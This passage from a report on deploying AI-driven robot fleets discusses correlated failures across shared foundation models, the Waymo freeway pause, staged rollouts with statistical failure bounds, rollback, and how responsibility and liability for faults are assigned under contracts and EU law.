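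An average failure rate doesn't show this risk, because a fleet that fails once a day has the same rate as one that fails 365 times on a single day each year. One person could handle one failure a day, but 365 in a day might stop the hospital's deliveries. Running 15,000 trials in one week also wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only when the winter decorations go up.

A mixed fleet offers some protection, because a fault in one maker's policy may leave the other robots working. The protection is weaker if makers use the same foundation model. As the first section described, several humanoid makers are adopting NVIDIA's GR00T models. Each maker adds its own training, so their robots may not share every weakness, but a site operator should check which model each brand uses before counting the brands as independent systems.

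Driverless cars offer a comparison. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, its second such pause of the year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of those two recalls still had no fix at the end of the month.

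Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, also reported by Fortune, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. A policy can be much safer than people on average and still have a weakness that affects every vehicle in an unusual situation.

Waymo kept its cars running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. A robot fleet can use the same approach. If a policy has trouble with one kind of doorway, fleet control can close those doorways to robots running that policy and let them work elsewhere. The site should list in advance which robots run which policy and where each job could go instead.

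### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update and collects evidence during normal work. A site with 50 robots that each do 100 tasks a day could install a new policy in three stages, continuing only if no task fails in a harmful way.

| Robots with the new policy | Duration | Tasks | 95% upper bound if none fails | Failures a day in the full fleet at that bound |
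|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 5 | 6 days | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 50 | 3 days | 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 |

If the new policy fails 1% of the time, the first robot to run it will probably fail about three times before anyone installs the update on the others. Installing it on every robot at once would cause about 50 failures on the first day. The first robot should work under supervision, handle cheap and varied items, and run at enough different hours to include the busy ones.

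The accuracy of these numbers depends on how reliably the site notices failures. If barcode scans and staff reports catch half of the wrong deliveries, the upper bound after 15,000 tasks without a recorded failure is about two wrong deliveries a day instead of one. Checking a random sample of deliveries by hand would help the site estimate how many failures it misses.

Before the first stage, the maker can run the new policy in "shadow mode". The old policy controls the robot while the new one receives the same camera images, and engineers compare the movements the two policies propose. This is safe and cheap, and it can reveal an obvious mistake. But each new image depends on what the old policy did, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new policy could finish the job if it controlled the robot.

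To roll back to the previous version, the site needs the old policy together with its settings, camera calibration and any instructions written for it. The site should also test the old policy after every change to the robot's other software, because an approved version may no longer work with a newer camera driver. A practice rollback would show how long the process takes and what happens to a robot that is holding a box at the time.

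Robots that use a cloud model need an extra safeguard because the supplier can change the model without anyone touching the robots, or withdraw the old version. The contract should let the site stay on an approved version for a set period and require notice before any change. The maker of Moxi 2.0 plans to keep retraining the robot's model, so a hospital that uses it could ask for the same notice and for results comparing the old and new versions on similar routes.

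Security updates can't always wait for a 12-day rollout. A site may have to fix a flaw like the one in Aethon's server the day it is discovered. Suppliers should therefore deliver security fixes separately from new policies, so that the site doesn't have to choose between leaving a known flaw unfixed and installing an untested policy on every robot.

### Who answers for a fault

VDA 5050 leaves responsibilities to the parties, so a contract has to assign them. The contract should make each company responsible for what it can control and require the records that would show what happened.

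| Party | What it should answer for | Records it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Unannounced changes and undisclosed weaknesses | Model versions and test results |
| Robot maker | The finished robot, including its policy and safety functions | Training changes, trial counts and test conditions |
| Integrator | Traffic logic, connections to the building and tests on site | Settings and acceptance results |
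| Operator | Use within the approved conditions, and staff training | Installed versions, incidents and changes to the building |

Faults are rarely the responsibility of one party alone. Suppose a robot delivers the wrong blood samples a week after a policy update. The hospital had also switched to a new supplier of sample boxes, and the integrator had not set fleet control to compare barcodes. The model supplier can point out that the robot maker retrained the model. The robot maker can argue that it never approved the new boxes. The integrator can argue that nobody ordered the barcode check, and the hospital can argue that nobody told it the boxes mattered.

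Engineers could settle much of this by using records to repeat the situation with both the old and new policies. If the old policy also picks the wrong box, the update probably wasn't the cause. If only the new policy does, the update is a more likely cause, and the maker has more to explain. This test works only if the site recorded the policy version and kept the camera images, and the maker still has the old policy.

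An operator can also take on a maker's duties by accident. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" becomes the manufacturer for the part of the machine the change affects, or for the whole machine if the change affects its overall safety. The term includes digital changes that the original maker didn't plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Retraining an arm to recognise another kind of box probably wouldn't qualify, but retraining it to hand sharp instruments to nurses might, so a hospital should get the maker's written agreement before doing that.

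The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient could claim against the supplier of a defective model as well as the robot's maker. But only individuals can claim under the directive. A factory that loses a day's production because all its robots stopped at once would have to rely on its contracts, and many of those cap the supplier's liability. The operator should compare that cap with the cost of a day without the fleet before putting the same model on every robot.
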